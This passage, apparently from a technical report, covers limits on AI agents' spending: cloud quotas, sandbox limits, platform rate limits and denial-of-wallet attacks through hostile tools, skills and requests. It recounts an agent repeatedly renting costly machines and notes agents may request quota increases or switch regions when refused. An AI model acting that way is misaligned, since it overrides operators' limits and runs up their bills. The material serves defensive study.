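| the agent requested five 48-processor machines | a ban on large machine types, or a quota of 5 processors | AWS refuses, and the machines cost nothing |
| it deployed the template again | a quota of 240 processors | AWS refuses the second set of machines, so they cost at most about $17 an hour |
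| the machines stood idle while the agent argued with volunteers | automatic removal after four hours | the first five machines cost about $70 |
| more copies appeared over the day | an alert for each large machine | the operator can find out within minutes |
| the operator stopped the agent | none needed for the agent | the machines run until someone deletes them |

The harness could also have prevented duplicate sets by choosing a fixed deployment name for each task, much as an idempotency key prevents duplicate refunds. Deploying a template twice under one name either changes the existing set or fails, so the agent presumably used a new name each time.

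### Why a cap on the run does not cover a machine

A model call costs nothing more once it ends, but a server adds to the bill every hour, even after a cap has stopped the run that rented it.

An expiring key doesn't stop that cost either. The DN42 agent's key would have stopped working within about a week. After that, the agent couldn't have created new machines, but it also couldn't have deleted the old ones, which would have kept running. At the price above, the first five alone would cost $2,933 in seven days.

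Gateways that count model spending don't help either, because a request to AWS for a server doesn't pass through them. Kelly recommends sending the agent's tool calls through a gateway that can refuse them or hold them for a person to approve. Waxell sells such a gateway, but Kelly acknowledges that an agent with its own AWS key can go around it, and that Waxell's budget feature counts model costs, not the cloud bill.

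### Limits inside a sandbox

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which an agent runs code. On Linux, the kernel (the core of the operating system) can enforce most of a sandbox's limits through *control groups*. A control group is a set of processes that share limits. Any process they start joins the same group, so an agent can't get more memory by splitting its work among several programs.

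| Limit | What it counts | What happens at the limit | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | seconds since the command started | the harness kills the command | a timeout message, perhaps with partial output |
| memory | memory used by everything in the sandbox | the kernel slows the processes at a soft limit and kills one or more at a hard limit | often just "Killed" or exit code 137 |
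| processor | processor time used | the kernel makes the processes wait | no message, only slower commands |
| processes | programs and threads running at once | the kernel refuses to start more | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |

The memory limit is the hardest to set because commands need such different amounts of memory. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the resources coding agents use, notes that a compiler may take gigabytes while reading a file takes almost nothing. A limit high enough for the compiler leaves most of the memory idle, but one set for reading files kills every build.

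AgentCgroup changes the memory limit with each tool call. *TideSand* (2026), which presents a system for running many agents' sandboxes on one machine, describes a version of this controller built for comparison. In that version, file tools and light commands may use 256 MiB more than the sandbox held when the call began, and package downloads may use 1 GiB more than that starting amount. Everything else can go up to the sandbox's full limit. These are soft limits, so a command that exceeds its allowance slows down instead of being killed.

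The controller becomes stricter when memory runs short, for example when more than 85% of the machine's memory is in use. It then protects the sandboxes doing heavy work and caps the light ones at their current use plus 256 MiB. If a light sandbox stays over its cap for three seconds, the kernel freezes it, pausing all its processes until the controller releases them.

Freezing a command loses no work, but it can use up the command's time limit. If the support agent's command has a 60-second timeout and spends 40 seconds frozen, the harness may kill it after only 20 seconds of work. The agent receives a timeout for a command that wasn't slow, and may retry it or rewrite code that was fine. The harness should not count frozen time toward the limit.

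If the kernel kills only the largest process in a sandbox, a database may die while the program that depends on it keeps running and reports confusing errors. AgentCgroup describes a Linux setting that makes the kernel kill the whole group of processes together. The harness should then tell the model what happened, for instance "The command used more than 2 GiB and was stopped. Process the file in smaller parts." If the harness returns only "Killed", the model is likely to run the same command again.

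In AgentCgroup's original design, the agent receives a notice when the controller slows its call, and it can then repeat the call with a request for more memory. This is safe as long as the sandbox has a hard limit that the agent can't change.

None of these limits would have mattered in the DN42 case, because a program that requests 240 processors from AWS needs hardly any memory and finishes in a second.

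### Quotas on a cluster and a cloud account

Companies often run sandboxes on a *cluster*, a pool of machines managed as one system, usually with software called Kubernetes. A cluster quota limits the total processors, memory or number of containers that one team's share of the cluster may request. The desk could set a quota of 16 processors for its agent, enough for four sandboxes with four processors each.

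If a request for a single container would exceed the quota, Kubernetes refuses it with an "exceeded quota" error that lists the amounts requested, used and allowed. But an agent usually asks for a *deployment*, an instruction to keep a certain number of containers running. Kubernetes accepts the deployment and reports success, then fails to start the containers. The agent may spend many turns waiting for them, so the harness should check for quota errors after every deployment. If the cluster automatically rents more machines when it is full, the operator also has to cap the number of machines.

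Cloud providers set quotas on each account. On AWS, the quota for ordinary servers counts their virtual processors, and separate quotas cover costly types such as machines with graphics processors. A launch that would exceed the quota fails. Towards the Cloud's *How to Fix AWS EC2 vCPU Limit Error* shows the error message, which states the current limit and includes a link for requesting a higher one. An agent with broad permissions may follow that link and request an increase itself.

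AWS's default processor limit varies too much to rely on. *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, lists 5 processors for standard machines and none for the costly types. The older text that a user quotes in *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances* gives 1,152 for standard machines and adds that new accounts may start lower. A limit of 1,152 would have let the DN42 agent start four complete sets of five machines but not a fifth, while a limit of 5 would have prevented it from starting even one machine.

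The quota can also rise without anyone at the company deciding to raise it. According to Aqua Security's *Instance vCPU On-Demand Based Limits*, AWS increases these quotas automatically as an account uses more, and a program can request an increase. The agent's key should therefore not include permission to change quotas. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, each quota applies to one region, a separate group of data centres, so an agent refused more machines in Ireland can try to start them in Frankfurt.

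### Rules that forbid costly machines

A company with several AWS accounts can apply a *service control policy*, a rule that sets the maximum permissions for anyone in an account. It can block all but a few small machine types and all but one region. AWS checks each request without waiting for billing data, so an agent that makes a forbidden request immediately gets a permission error. InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent workload, so that strict rules don't interfere with the company's other work.

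A rule on machine types does not limit how many machines an agent can start. An agent restricted to two-processor machines can still start 500 of them, just as a $50 refund limit allows any number of $49 refunds. The quota caps the total. Kelly notes that neither control accounts for what a particular run has already spent, so one run can use up the whole quota and leave nothing for the others.

### The worst-case sum

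An operator can calculate the most that rented machines could cost before anyone deletes them:

worst case = machines allowed × hourly price × hours until cleanup

On AWS it is easier to count processors, because the quota is measured in processors. The machine priced above costs 7.3 cents per processor per hour. If nobody checks the account from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, cleanup can be delayed by up to 63 hours.

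| Processors allowed | Cost per hour | Over the weekend | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.36 | $23 | $262 |
| 40 | $2.91 | $183 | $2,095 |
| 240 | $17.46 | $1,100 | $12,571 |
| 1,152 | $83.81 | $5,280 | $60,342 |

If the support desk can afford to lose $500 over a 63-hour weekend, at 7.3 cents per processor-hour its ceiling is about 109 processors. If rebuilding a customer's reports takes eight processors and at most four such tickets overlap, the desk needs 32. AWS recommends a buffer of 10% to 30% on top of current and planned use, and a 25% buffer brings the total to 40. Because 40 is below the ceiling, the desk should use it as the limit, and its worst weekend would cost $183.

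If the account's quota is 1,152 processors, the desk can enforce a limit of 40 in a small program that starts servers for the agent. The program holds the AWS key and counts the processors in use before each launch. It needs the same kind of lock as a shared budget counter.

The calculation has to use the price of the most expensive machine the rules allow. If the agent may choose a type that costs ten times as much per processor, the $183 becomes $1,830.

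The sum also leaves out disks, load balancers and data traffic, and traffic can cost far more than the machine. An m8g.12xlarge costs about $3.50 an hour and can move up to 22.5 gigabits a second. At a tenth of that speed it would send about 1,000 gigabytes an hour, and if the provider charged nine cents a gigabyte, the traffic would cost about $90 an hour. An operator whose agent sends large amounts of data needs a separate limit on traffic.

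### Expiry times and automatic removal

The time until cleanup is often the easiest part of the sum to reduce. The program that starts a machine can label it with the run's name and an expiry time, and a second program can run every few minutes and delete whatever has expired. The agent must not be able to change the labels or stop the second program. A rule that blocks any machine without a label covers attempts to start one some other way.

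Cleanup should delete everything the agent created. Deleting a server may leave its extra disks and load balancer behind, while deleting a deployment created from a template normally removes all its parts. A server can shut itself down on a timer, but on AWS by default this only stops the machine, and its disk continues to cost money.

An expiry time also lets the harness count a server toward the run's budget, because it gives the server a maximum cost to reserve. If an eight-processor server costs 58 cents an hour and expires after two hours, the harness can set aside $1.16 of the run's $5 when it starts the server. If the agent deletes the server after 30 minutes, the harness returns 87 cents.

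Expiry doesn't limit the total cost of an agent that replaces each server as it disappears. The quota still caps the cost per hour, but the total grows until someone stops the agent. Expiry can also cut off long jobs. If servers expire after two hours, a six-hour job fails unless someone extends the deadline, and any results stored only on the server are lost. The agent should save its results elsewhere as it works, and a person or the harness should approve extensions.

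Many accounts contain forgotten machines with no label. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) presents an agent that searches an account for idle and unlabelled resources and writes commands to delete them. A person should read those commands before running them, since a disk that looks abandoned may hold the only copy of some data. For servers that the company's own agent started, the company can keep a list and shut them down on a timer, which requires no judgment.

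### Alerts on creation

An alert sent when a server is created can arrive about a day before the cost appears in the billing data. If the DN42 operator had received an alert 10 minutes after the first deployment, the five machines would have cost about $3 by then. Over the whole day, the bill grew by an average of $272 an hour.

InfoQ recommends setting up alerts for new servers, new template deployments and calls to AI models before the agent gets its first key. At the support desk, an alert for every server would soon stop being useful, because the agent rents servers for ordinary tickets. The desk should set alerts only for unusual events, such as a machine with more than eight processors, a second deployment for the same ticket or a server in a region the desk never uses.

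If the DN42 operator had slept through such an alert for eight hours, they would have lost about $2,200 at $272 an hour. A program can respond instead by removing the agent's permission to create anything while leaving its permission to delete. Machines that may be doing useful work keep running, and a person can decide in the morning which ones to shut down.

Creation records also don't depend on prices. Dina (2026), in *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*, traced the false AWS bills of July 2026 to an error in unit prices, which would not have affected a count of servers.

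Alerts on new resources miss costs that grow without anything new being created. A server that the agent started properly on Monday can begin sending terabytes of data on Thursday, but traffic measurements can catch this within minutes. A forgotten disk costs the same every month, so a cost alert works well for it despite being slow.

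## Limits that platforms put on accounts

An agent usually reaches other people through services its operator doesn't run, such as an email provider, a code-hosting site or a social network. Most of these services give each account a *quota*, a fixed allowance of messages, posts or other actions per hour or day. The service itself counts the actions, so a quota can limit harm to other people even if the operator has set no limits.

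### The most one account can do in a day

The quotas below come from Google's rules for Gmail, GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, the help pages of X (formerly Twitter), and Meta's *Messaging Limits*, which covers businesses on WhatsApp.

| Account | Quota | Most it could do in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, paid company plan | 2,000 messages; 3,000 outside recipients, of whom 2,000 can be different people | email 2,000 customers, or email one customer 2,000 times |
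| GitHub | in general, 80 requests a minute and 500 an hour that create content | post 12,000 comments or other items |
| X, unverified | 50 posts, 200 replies, 500 private messages, 400 new follows | take 1,150 actions, 700 of them replies or private messages |
| WhatsApp, new business | messages to 250 people | message 250 people |
| WhatsApp, top level | none | no maximum |

The damage an account can do within its quota depends on what the service counts. Google counts recipients as well as messages, but one Gmail message can go to 500 people outside the company, so four messages could reach 2,000 customers within seconds. On GitHub, where developers store and review code, an agent could use up an hour's allowance in just over six minutes, and each comment can notify everyone who follows the discussion. One wrong post on X can reach all of the account's followers, and no quota limits that.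 The nearest equivalent for payments is a card's credit limit or a bank's daily transfer limit, which varies by customer.

Meta counts the people a business contacts, which is a better measure of the harm, but it counts them only when the business writes first. Replies to customers who have recently written don't count, so the quota would hardly restrict the support agent's ordinary work.

The WhatsApp limit can also rise during an incident. Once a business has earned a limit of 2,000 people, Meta can raise it to 10,000, then to 100,000, and then remove it. Each increase takes up to six hours and requires good message quality and use of at least half the current limit in the past seven days. An agent that sent plausible but wrong messages could go from a limit of 2,000 to no limit in about 18 hours, and its heavy use would help it qualify for each increase.

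### How platforms have responded to agents

Agents opened 110 million *pull requests* in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers, often volunteers, have to review. An agent can write one in minutes, but GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* notes that a person still takes about as long as ever to review it.

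GitHub's general quota does little to help these maintainers. Schmalbach, a software developer, cites the open-source project Kyverno, which received 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. Even if one account had opened them all, its rate would have been 80 an hour, less than a sixth of what GitHub allows.

In June 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers cap how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open in a project at once (GitHub, 2026). An agent's pull requests count toward the limit of the person it works for. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, an organisation has been able to set the cap for all its projects together (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Maintainers can also stop outsiders from filing issues such as bug reports (Visual Studio Magazine, *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators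 Only*, 2026).

The cap limits how many pull requests an account can have open in a project at once, but not how many it can open in a day. An agent that reaches a cap of three can close one pull request and open another, and repeat this until it reaches GitHub's general quota. GitHub also acknowledges that the cap doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of projects at once. An account could open one in each of 500 projects within an hour without exceeding any project's cap or the general quota. GitHub is exploring controls that work across projects.

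X has removed some actions from its API, the interface through which software reads and writes posts, and started charging for others. *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of X's changelog, lists the changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | X removed liking and following from free access, to fight fake engagement |
| February 2026 | X began to charge by use, and allowed programs to reply to a post only if its author had mentioned or quoted the replying account |
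| April 2026 | X set the price at 1.5 cents for a post and 20 cents for a post with a link, and removed following, liking and quoting from all its standard plans |

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, presented the rule on replies as the first step of "Operation Kill the bots". The charges replaced flat plans at $200 and $5,000, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026).

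Opening more accounts can get around a per-account quota, but it doesn't reduce the price of each post. At 20 cents per link, one account that posts 50 links a day pays $10 a day, and 1,000 such accounts pay $10,000. Someone who earns less than 20 cents from each link loses money however many accounts they have. But the price applies only to posts made through the API, so a program that operates the website in a browser pays nothing.

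X forbids browser automation and permanently suspends accounts that use it. X's *Developer Guidelines* also require an automated account to carry a label, name its operator and link to an account that a person manages. Operators need X's approval before deploying AI-written replies.

### When the operator's own controls fail

Google counts an account's messages on its own servers, where an agent can't change the count. If a developer releases the support agent without its email cap, Gmail still won't send more than 2,000 messages in 24 hours. The desk's spending limits would help much less, because the $500 nightly limit would cover the model's output for more than 60,000 short emails.

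Quotas give this protection only if the agent can't get a larger allowance. An agent with a payment card could buy verification on X, and one with administrator rights could add users to the company's Google account, each with a new allowance. The operator should withhold both from the agent.

Platforms also set quotas to suit their own needs more than the operator's. X says its limits are meant to reduce strain on its systems. Gmail's limit of 2,000 messages a day is five times the number of tickets the support desk receives, so it would not stop an agent from emailing a wrong answer to every customer who wrote in that day.

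Google and GitHub both warn that they may change their limits without notice. X did so when it cut the daily limit for unverified accounts from 2,400 posts to 50, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*. A company whose agent published 60 service updates a day would have found out about the cut when the posts failed. An unannounced increase could be worse for safety, because no request would fail and the operator would keep relying on the old limit. GitHub's limit on creating content is hard to monitor even when it stays the same, because GitHub offers no way to check how much is left.

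Many quotas also apply to each account separately, so an operator with ten accounts has ten times the allowance. In Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, Bier says that X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. At 200 replies a day each, those accounts could have posted 8.4 million replies a day without any of them exceeding its quota. X forbids people from creating extra accounts or apps to get around its limits, but it can enforce this rule only when it detects them.

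Meta used to limit how many people a company could message from each phone number. Now all the numbers in a company's business portfolio share one allowance, according to 360dialog's *Capacity, Quality Rating, and Messaging Limits*, so a company can no longer reach more people just by adding numbers to its portfolio.

### Objections from people who automate legitimately

X's rule on replies also blocks some harmless uses. Ordinal, which makes a publishing tool, tells its customers that an account can now comment through the tool only on its own posts, posts whose author has tagged it, and posts that quote it. A chief executive can't use the tool to comment on the company's announcement unless the company tags them first. X says replies should be by invitation. The rule doesn't apply to customers on X's Enterprise plan, so a large company can pay to avoid it, while a small one has to post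 by hand.

The limit of 50 posts affects people who don't automate anything. heise online's *X* reports that several users had already hit it. It is unclear from X's wording whether the cheapest subscription, at €3.50 a month, removes the limit, because that subscription doesn't include verification.

Digital Today reports worries that GitHub's tighter controls could make it harder for people to contribute to a project for the first time, and describes the cap as a compromise. Schmalbach notes that new contributors sometimes open rough pull requests while they learn. GitHub is planning automatic exemptions based on account age, membership of an organisation or an earlier accepted change, which would do little for someone with a new account. But a cap of two or three hardly restricts a person making a first contribution. It mostly affects people who submit many changes at once, and the maintainers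 GitHub quotes say such submissions were overwhelming them. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, describes enthusiastic users who sent many pull requests that needed nearly identical reviews.

Some projects judge each contribution instead of capping the number. According to Schmalbach, Kubernetes requires anyone submitting AI-assisted changes to test, understand and explain them and answer reviewers' comments themselves. A careful contributor can submit any number of changes under this rule, but it takes more of the maintainers' time than a cap, because they have to look at a pull request before they can tell whether its author understands it.

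### When a person and an agent share a quota

Many platforms apply a single quota to a person and that person's agent. Google counts messages sent by anyone with delegated access to a mailbox toward the mailbox owner's limit. If the support agent sends 2,000 emails from an employee's account, the employee may be unable to send any for up to 24 hours, though mail still arrives. If the emails were wrong, nobody can send a correction from that account until the block ends.

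On GitHub, a person's own programs and most apps acting for that person share 5,000 requests an hour. If a developer's coding agent starts ten sub-agents and each checks every five seconds whether a test has finished, they make 120 requests a minute and use up the allowance in about 42 minutes. The developer's other tools then stop working for the rest of the hour. Some apps on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan have a limit of 15,000, but their requests still reduce what is left for the person. In GitHub's example, after such an app makes 10,000 requests, it can make 5,000 more, but the person's own access tokens can make none. The limit on creating content also counts what people do on the website, so an agent that posts 500 comments in an hour can leave its user unable to comment.

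A separate account for the agent avoids most of these lockouts. On GitHub, the operator can install the agent as an app with its own allowance of at least 5,000 requests an hour. For email, the agent can have its own address instead of access to an employee's mailbox. But a second mailbox raises the number of customers the company could email by mistake in a day from 2,000 to 4,000, so the operator still needs to set its own limit on the total.

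Separating accounts doesn't work everywhere. A second WhatsApp number shares the first one's message allowance, so a marketing agent could use up the messages that the support desk needs for follow-ups. X can suspend accounts associated with one that breaks its *Automation rules*, which might include those of the people who run the agent.

### A lower limit under the quota

An operator should treat a platform's quota as the outermost limit and set a lower one in its own software. For a shared Gmail account, the lower limit has to leave room for the staff's own messages and for correcting the agent's mistakes. If the agent sends *n* wrong emails, the staff may need to send *n* corrections, so

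2 × *n* + the staff's other messages ≤ 2,000

If the staff send 300 messages a day, the agent's limit can be at most 850. The support desk gets 400 tickets a day, so it needs much less than that. It could allow the agent 500 emails in any 24 hours and set a separate limit on messages to one person.

The operator's limit should use the same kind of period as the platform's, which for Google and Meta is a moving 24 hours.

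Sometimes a platform's quota is lower than the operator would choose. The operator then has to reserve part of it for the most important posts. For example, if a company that publishes service updates on X were limited to 50 posts a day, it could allow its agent 40 routine updates and save ten for outages.

If an operator's software sets a limit below a platform's quota and the agent still hits the quota, either that limit has failed or something else is using the account. The harness should stop the agent and alert a person instead of waiting for the quota to reset. GitHub warns that it may ban an integration that keeps sending requests while over its limit, and Google may permanently block an account from sending email if it sends spam.

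## Attacks that run up the victim's bill

An agent spends its operator's money in response to text from other people, some of whom may want it to spend as much as possible. *Denial of wallet* is an attack that makes the victim pay for unwanted use of a metered service. Unlike an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which takes a website offline with a flood of traffic, it can leave the service working normally while the bill grows.

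### From serverless computing to language models

Zhang and colleagues credit Daniel Kelly, Frank Glavin and Enda Barrett with formalizing the idea in 2021 for serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's code only when a request arrives, starts as many copies as the traffic requires and charges for each use. A serverless program answers every request in a flood of junk traffic and the customer pays for all of them, whereas a single rented server might crash, which would at least limit the bill.

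A serverless request usually costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so an attacker needs millions of them to run up a large bill. Requests that call a language model cost far more. At the Fable 5.2 prices used throughout this report, a routine support ticket costs about 25 cents (13 for input and 12 for output), and a hard one can cost several dollars.

OWASP, a security community, publishes a ranked list of risks for applications built on language models. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* gives denial of wallet as one example of uncontrolled use, along with overloading a service and copying a model by querying it many times. The entry ranked last of ten in 2025 and rose to sixth in the 2026 edition, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the changes by the security company Invicti. The new entry emphasizes that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation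 at negligible cost to themselves". It warns that counting requests is no longer enough and recommends spending caps, controls that count tokens, and circuit breakers for agents.

The rise doesn't show that these attacks became more common. Practitioners' votes determine three quarters of each risk's score, and 7,714 recorded incidents determine the rest. The incidents come from public vulnerability databases, and a company that receives a large bill probably has little reason to report it there.

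### Outsiders, stolen keys and hostile tools

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Where a limit can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| costly requests | messages to the agent | the harness, with limits per run and per user |
| stolen key | the password for the model provider or gateway | the provider or the gateway |
| hostile tool | the results a tool returns | the harness, before a result reaches the model |

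Anyone who can write to the support desk can trigger runs of its agent. Ten thousand routine emails would cost the desk about $2,500, while ten thousand emails that each push a run to its $3 cap would cost $30,000. A limit on the number of tickets doesn't account for this difference.

The attacker can also be a paying customer. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied companies that sell software with a built-in agent for a flat subscription, so extra use costs the customer nothing. In the attack, a customer connects a tool that reports the status of a background process and asks the agent to confirm that the process has finished. If new changes keep arriving, the process never finishes and the agent keeps checking. In one test, the agent had to create a chat channel and post a message, which normally took five tool calls. Under attack it made 200, the most the test allowed. When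 no new changes arrived, the agent checked once and stopped normally.

A thief with a stolen key calls the provider directly, so a cap in the victim's agent harness doesn't apply to those requests. Google's threat researchers reported that victims have lost hundreds of thousands of dollars this way. The provider's own rate limits help little. They allow $64 a minute for Fable 5.2, so a thief with the desk's key could spend about $92,000 in a day and reach Anthropic's monthly cap of $200,000 in a little over two days.

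In an attack through a hostile tool, the victim's own agent sends the requests. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. The attacker may run such a tool or have broken into one that the operator already trusts.

### Why a tool's reply keeps costing money

Zhang and colleagues explain how a hostile tool can raise the bill without the victim's key or access to the victim's machines. The tool answers a normal request with a plausible result that is far longer than necessary, and suggests another call. The harness adds the result to the history, and the provider charges for it again on every later turn.

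Suppose a tool returns 20,000 tokens on the first turn of a 50-turn support run. The next call reads them as new text for 16 cents, and the remaining 48 calls read them from the cache for 0.4 cents each, so the result costs about 35 cents. Without caching, it would cost $7.84. If every tool result were that long, the run's input would cost $12.63 with caching, instead of $1.34.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in 243 runs, some of them honest runs for comparison, across six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. Total input reached as much as 14,293 times the input of the first call. Of the 69 attacked runs with a list price, 51 cost more than 10 cents. The median cost was 72 cents and the highest was $3.40. No honest run with a list price cost more than 2.5 cents.

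Those dollar amounts are calculated with all input billed at the full rate. In a smaller check that counted cache discounts, attacked runs cost only 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as honest ones. Every run in that check made four tool calls, so the attacker gained little when the agent stopped on schedule. Most of the damage comes from making the agent continue. Across the main experiment, the average number of turns had a correlation of 0.79 with the size of the attack. On Llama 3.3, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two turns and did little harm, but the model's behavior varied so much between runs that an operator can't count on it to stop.

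Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public MCP projects for limits on tokens, request rates, repeated calls or spending. They found a visible limit in 71 projects, and none had all four kinds. The search relied on text patterns, although manual checks of a sample agreed with it. The result reflects the habits of tool developers more than how exposed agents are, because an operator can put all four limits in the harness, and an attacker who writes a tool will leave them out anyway.

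### Ratios that measure different things

Other studies report much smaller multiples, mostly because they measure something else. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tool servers so that agents went through a long, needless procedure before getting the result. The agents usually still answered correctly. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tried a similar idea on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, using a harmful *skill*, an add-on containing instructions and a small program. Use rose to 6 to 7 times normal in a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 2.7 to 16.4 times normal in measurements on three models.

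| Study | What the ratio compares | Highest ratio | Amounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | all input in a run with the input of its first call | 14,293 | at most $3.40 for a run |
| Zhou and colleagues | output per question with and without the attack | 658 | 57,255 tokens instead of 87 |
| Yu and colleagues | tool calls or requests with and without the attack | 94 | about 2,720 requests instead of 29 |
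| Dong and colleagues | input in an attacked run with input in a normal request | 16.4 | 29 cents instead of 2 |

The ratios measure different things, so the largest doesn't identify the most dangerous attack. By Zhang's measure, a 100-turn run of the support agent with no attack has a ratio of about 2,080, because its total input is 10.4 million tokens and its first prompt is 5,000. By the other three measures, the same run would have a ratio of 1. Zhou's figure of 658 is so high partly because the normal answer was only 87 tokens long. Across six models and two sets of tasks, the smallest increase was about 66 times.

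Yu's ratios depend on the cap at which the test stopped the agent. With a cap of 200 rounds, an agent that normally made five calls made 200, a ratio of 40. In another test on the same task, with a cap of 40 rounds, the ratio was 10. A higher cap would probably have produced a higher ratio. The average ratio over five sets of business tasks, about 10, is a fairer summary of the study.

Dong and colleagues also found that models with access to a command line often wrote a short script to do the needless work. Gemini's output stayed under 1,300 tokens, and most of the extra cost came from rereading the history. In Zhou's simulated environment, the models wrote the long text themselves. An operator therefore needs to limit both input and output.

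In all of these studies, a single attacked run cost a few dollars at most. At Fable 5.2's prices, Zhou's 57,255 output tokens would cost $2.29. The larger risk is that a hostile tool can affect every run that uses it. If each of the support desk's 400 daily tickets cost $3.40, the desk would pay $1,360 a day instead of about $100. When a company runs its own models, an attack also slows other work on the same machines. In Zhou's tests, that work ran at about half its normal speed.

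### Limits on what a tool can add

Content filters are a poor defence because they look for harmful or manipulative text, and a tool result can be very expensive without containing any. Zhang and colleagues put four limits in the harness, which checks them after a tool returns and before the next model call. The table shows the middle of the several settings they tried.

| What the harness limits | Middle setting | Effect on honest work in the tests |
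|---|---|---|
| size of a prompt | 20,000 tokens | a fixed limit of this size stopped none of 1,050 runs |
| growth since the previous call | 10,000 tokens, or 3 times the first prompt | stopped 2 of 1,050 runs |
| repeated tool calls | 5 turns in a row, 15 calls in all | stopped all 60 longer workflows |
| total spending | 10 cents | stopped 7 of the 60 longer workflows |

A size limit is the simplest to apply, but the right figure depends on the agent. The support agent's prompt passes 20,000 tokens on turn 9, so this setting would end many legitimate tickets. The desk could limit each tool result instead, for example to 10,000 tokens. The harness should add a notice for the model when it cuts a result, and the limit has to leave room for files the agent needs to read in full.

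The growth check compares each prompt with the one before it. The support agent normally adds about 2,000 tokens a turn, so a jump of 20,000 stands out whatever the total. This check usually caught attacks first. When Zhang and colleagues turned it off, the other limits stopped five of the six types of attack two to four turns later, after they had cost 10 to 15 cents instead of 1 or 2. Both false alarms came from the growth check's rule about the first prompt, which can misfire when that prompt is very short.

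Limits on repeated calls can't easily separate attacks from long jobs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the middle setting of these limits ended all 60 honest workflows, which had 8 to 12 steps, on the sixth turn. They then made the limit on consecutive turns depend on how fast the history was growing, so a long job could continue if it added little text each turn. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the four limits together still stopped every attack in the test.

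The spending limit covers any costs the other limits miss, such as those from a tool that gets the model to write long answers. It also sets the most an attack can cost, to within the cost of one call.

Together, the limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay, at each of the three settings. A replay can't show how an attacker would adapt, but in live tests the limits also stopped 23 of 25 attacked runs before the next model call. The provider's own limit on request size ended the other two.

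Compression reduces the cost of text that has passed these checks. The harness replaces a long result with the facts the task needs, so a 20,000-token delivery record might become one line with the parcel number, date and status. Zhang and colleagues tested compression with two providers, on 12 ordinary tasks and 12 that depended on earlier results. On the ordinary tasks, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than compressing or deleting old results. On the tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with compressed history solved 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. When the harness deleted old results, they solved only 2 of 12 with each provider.

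In that test, ordinary software compressed the tool results without an extra model call. This suits tools whose results have a predictable format, but a web page or a long email is harder to shorten without losing something important. The harness should also compress a result before adding it to the history, because changing it later would break the prompt cache.

### When reaching the cap is the attack

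A spending cap limits the bill but can interrupt service, which suits some attackers just as well. Suppose the support desk keeps its limits of $3 a run and $500 a night. An attacker who can push every run to its cap can use up the night's budget with 167 emails. The desk still pays $500, and the agent answers nobody until morning.

Lowering the cap on each run doesn't prevent these attacks. In Zhou's tests, limits on tokens and tool calls bounded the cost of an attack, but the attack still succeeded against most models and used up whatever allowance was left. Lower caps also stop legitimate runs that need more tokens or tool calls.

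One defense is to give every run a small budget and release more only when it makes progress. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 24 benign workflows with the model Mistral Small 4. They compared a fixed cap of 10 cents per run with a cap that started at 10 cents, rose to 13 after the run had completed seven of its ten milestones, and rose to 16 after all ten. Software outside the model checked the milestones, and progress reported by the model or a tool did not count.

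| Rule | Workflows finished correctly | Stopped by the cap too early | Average cost of a run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed 10-cent cap | 13 of 24 | 9 | 9.9 cents | 18.3 cents |
| cap extended on progress | 22 of 24 | 0 | 11.3 cents | 12.3 cents |

The extended cap cost more per run but about a third less per success, because the work from nine runs under the fixed cap was thrown away. The size of the difference is less certain than it looks in the table. Under the fixed cap, 4 of 12 workflows finished when it was tested first, with an empty cache, and 9 of 12 finished when it was tested second and the workflows could reuse cached text. Under the extended cap, 11 of 12 finished in either order.

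The test also didn't include a fixed cap of 16 cents, which might have let just as many honest workflows finish. The advantage of checking progress is that a run that makes none still stops at 10 cents. Since all 24 workflows were honest, the test doesn't show how much money that would save during an attack.

The support desk could cap each run at $1 and raise the cap to $3 once the harness confirms a milestone, such as finding the error in the customer's logs that matches the complaint. An attacker whose tickets make no real progress would then need 500 of them to use up the night's budget instead of 167. The rule depends on good milestones, because a harness that can't recognize real progress on an unusual ticket will stop an honest run at $1.

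Checking whether the task is complete would also help against an attack like Yu's, in which every attacked run finished the customer's real task. Once the harness confirmed that the channel existed and the message was posted, it could refuse further spending and report that the background update was still pending.

### Separate limits for each user, key and tool

A shared budget lets one attacker spend everyone's allowance. OWASP recommends limiting how much any single user or source can request in a given period. For agents, a dollar limit works better than a request limit, because one ticket can cost twelve times as much as another.

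If the desk allows $10 of agent work per customer in any 24 hours, one customer can use up at most a fiftieth of the $500. The attacker would need 50 customer accounts. Opening them may be easy if accounts are free, so the desk could also reserve most of the budget for established customers:

| Who writes | Limit for one sender | Share of the night's $500 |
|---|---|---|
| paying customers who have signed in | $10 | $400 |
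| everybody else | $3 | $100 |

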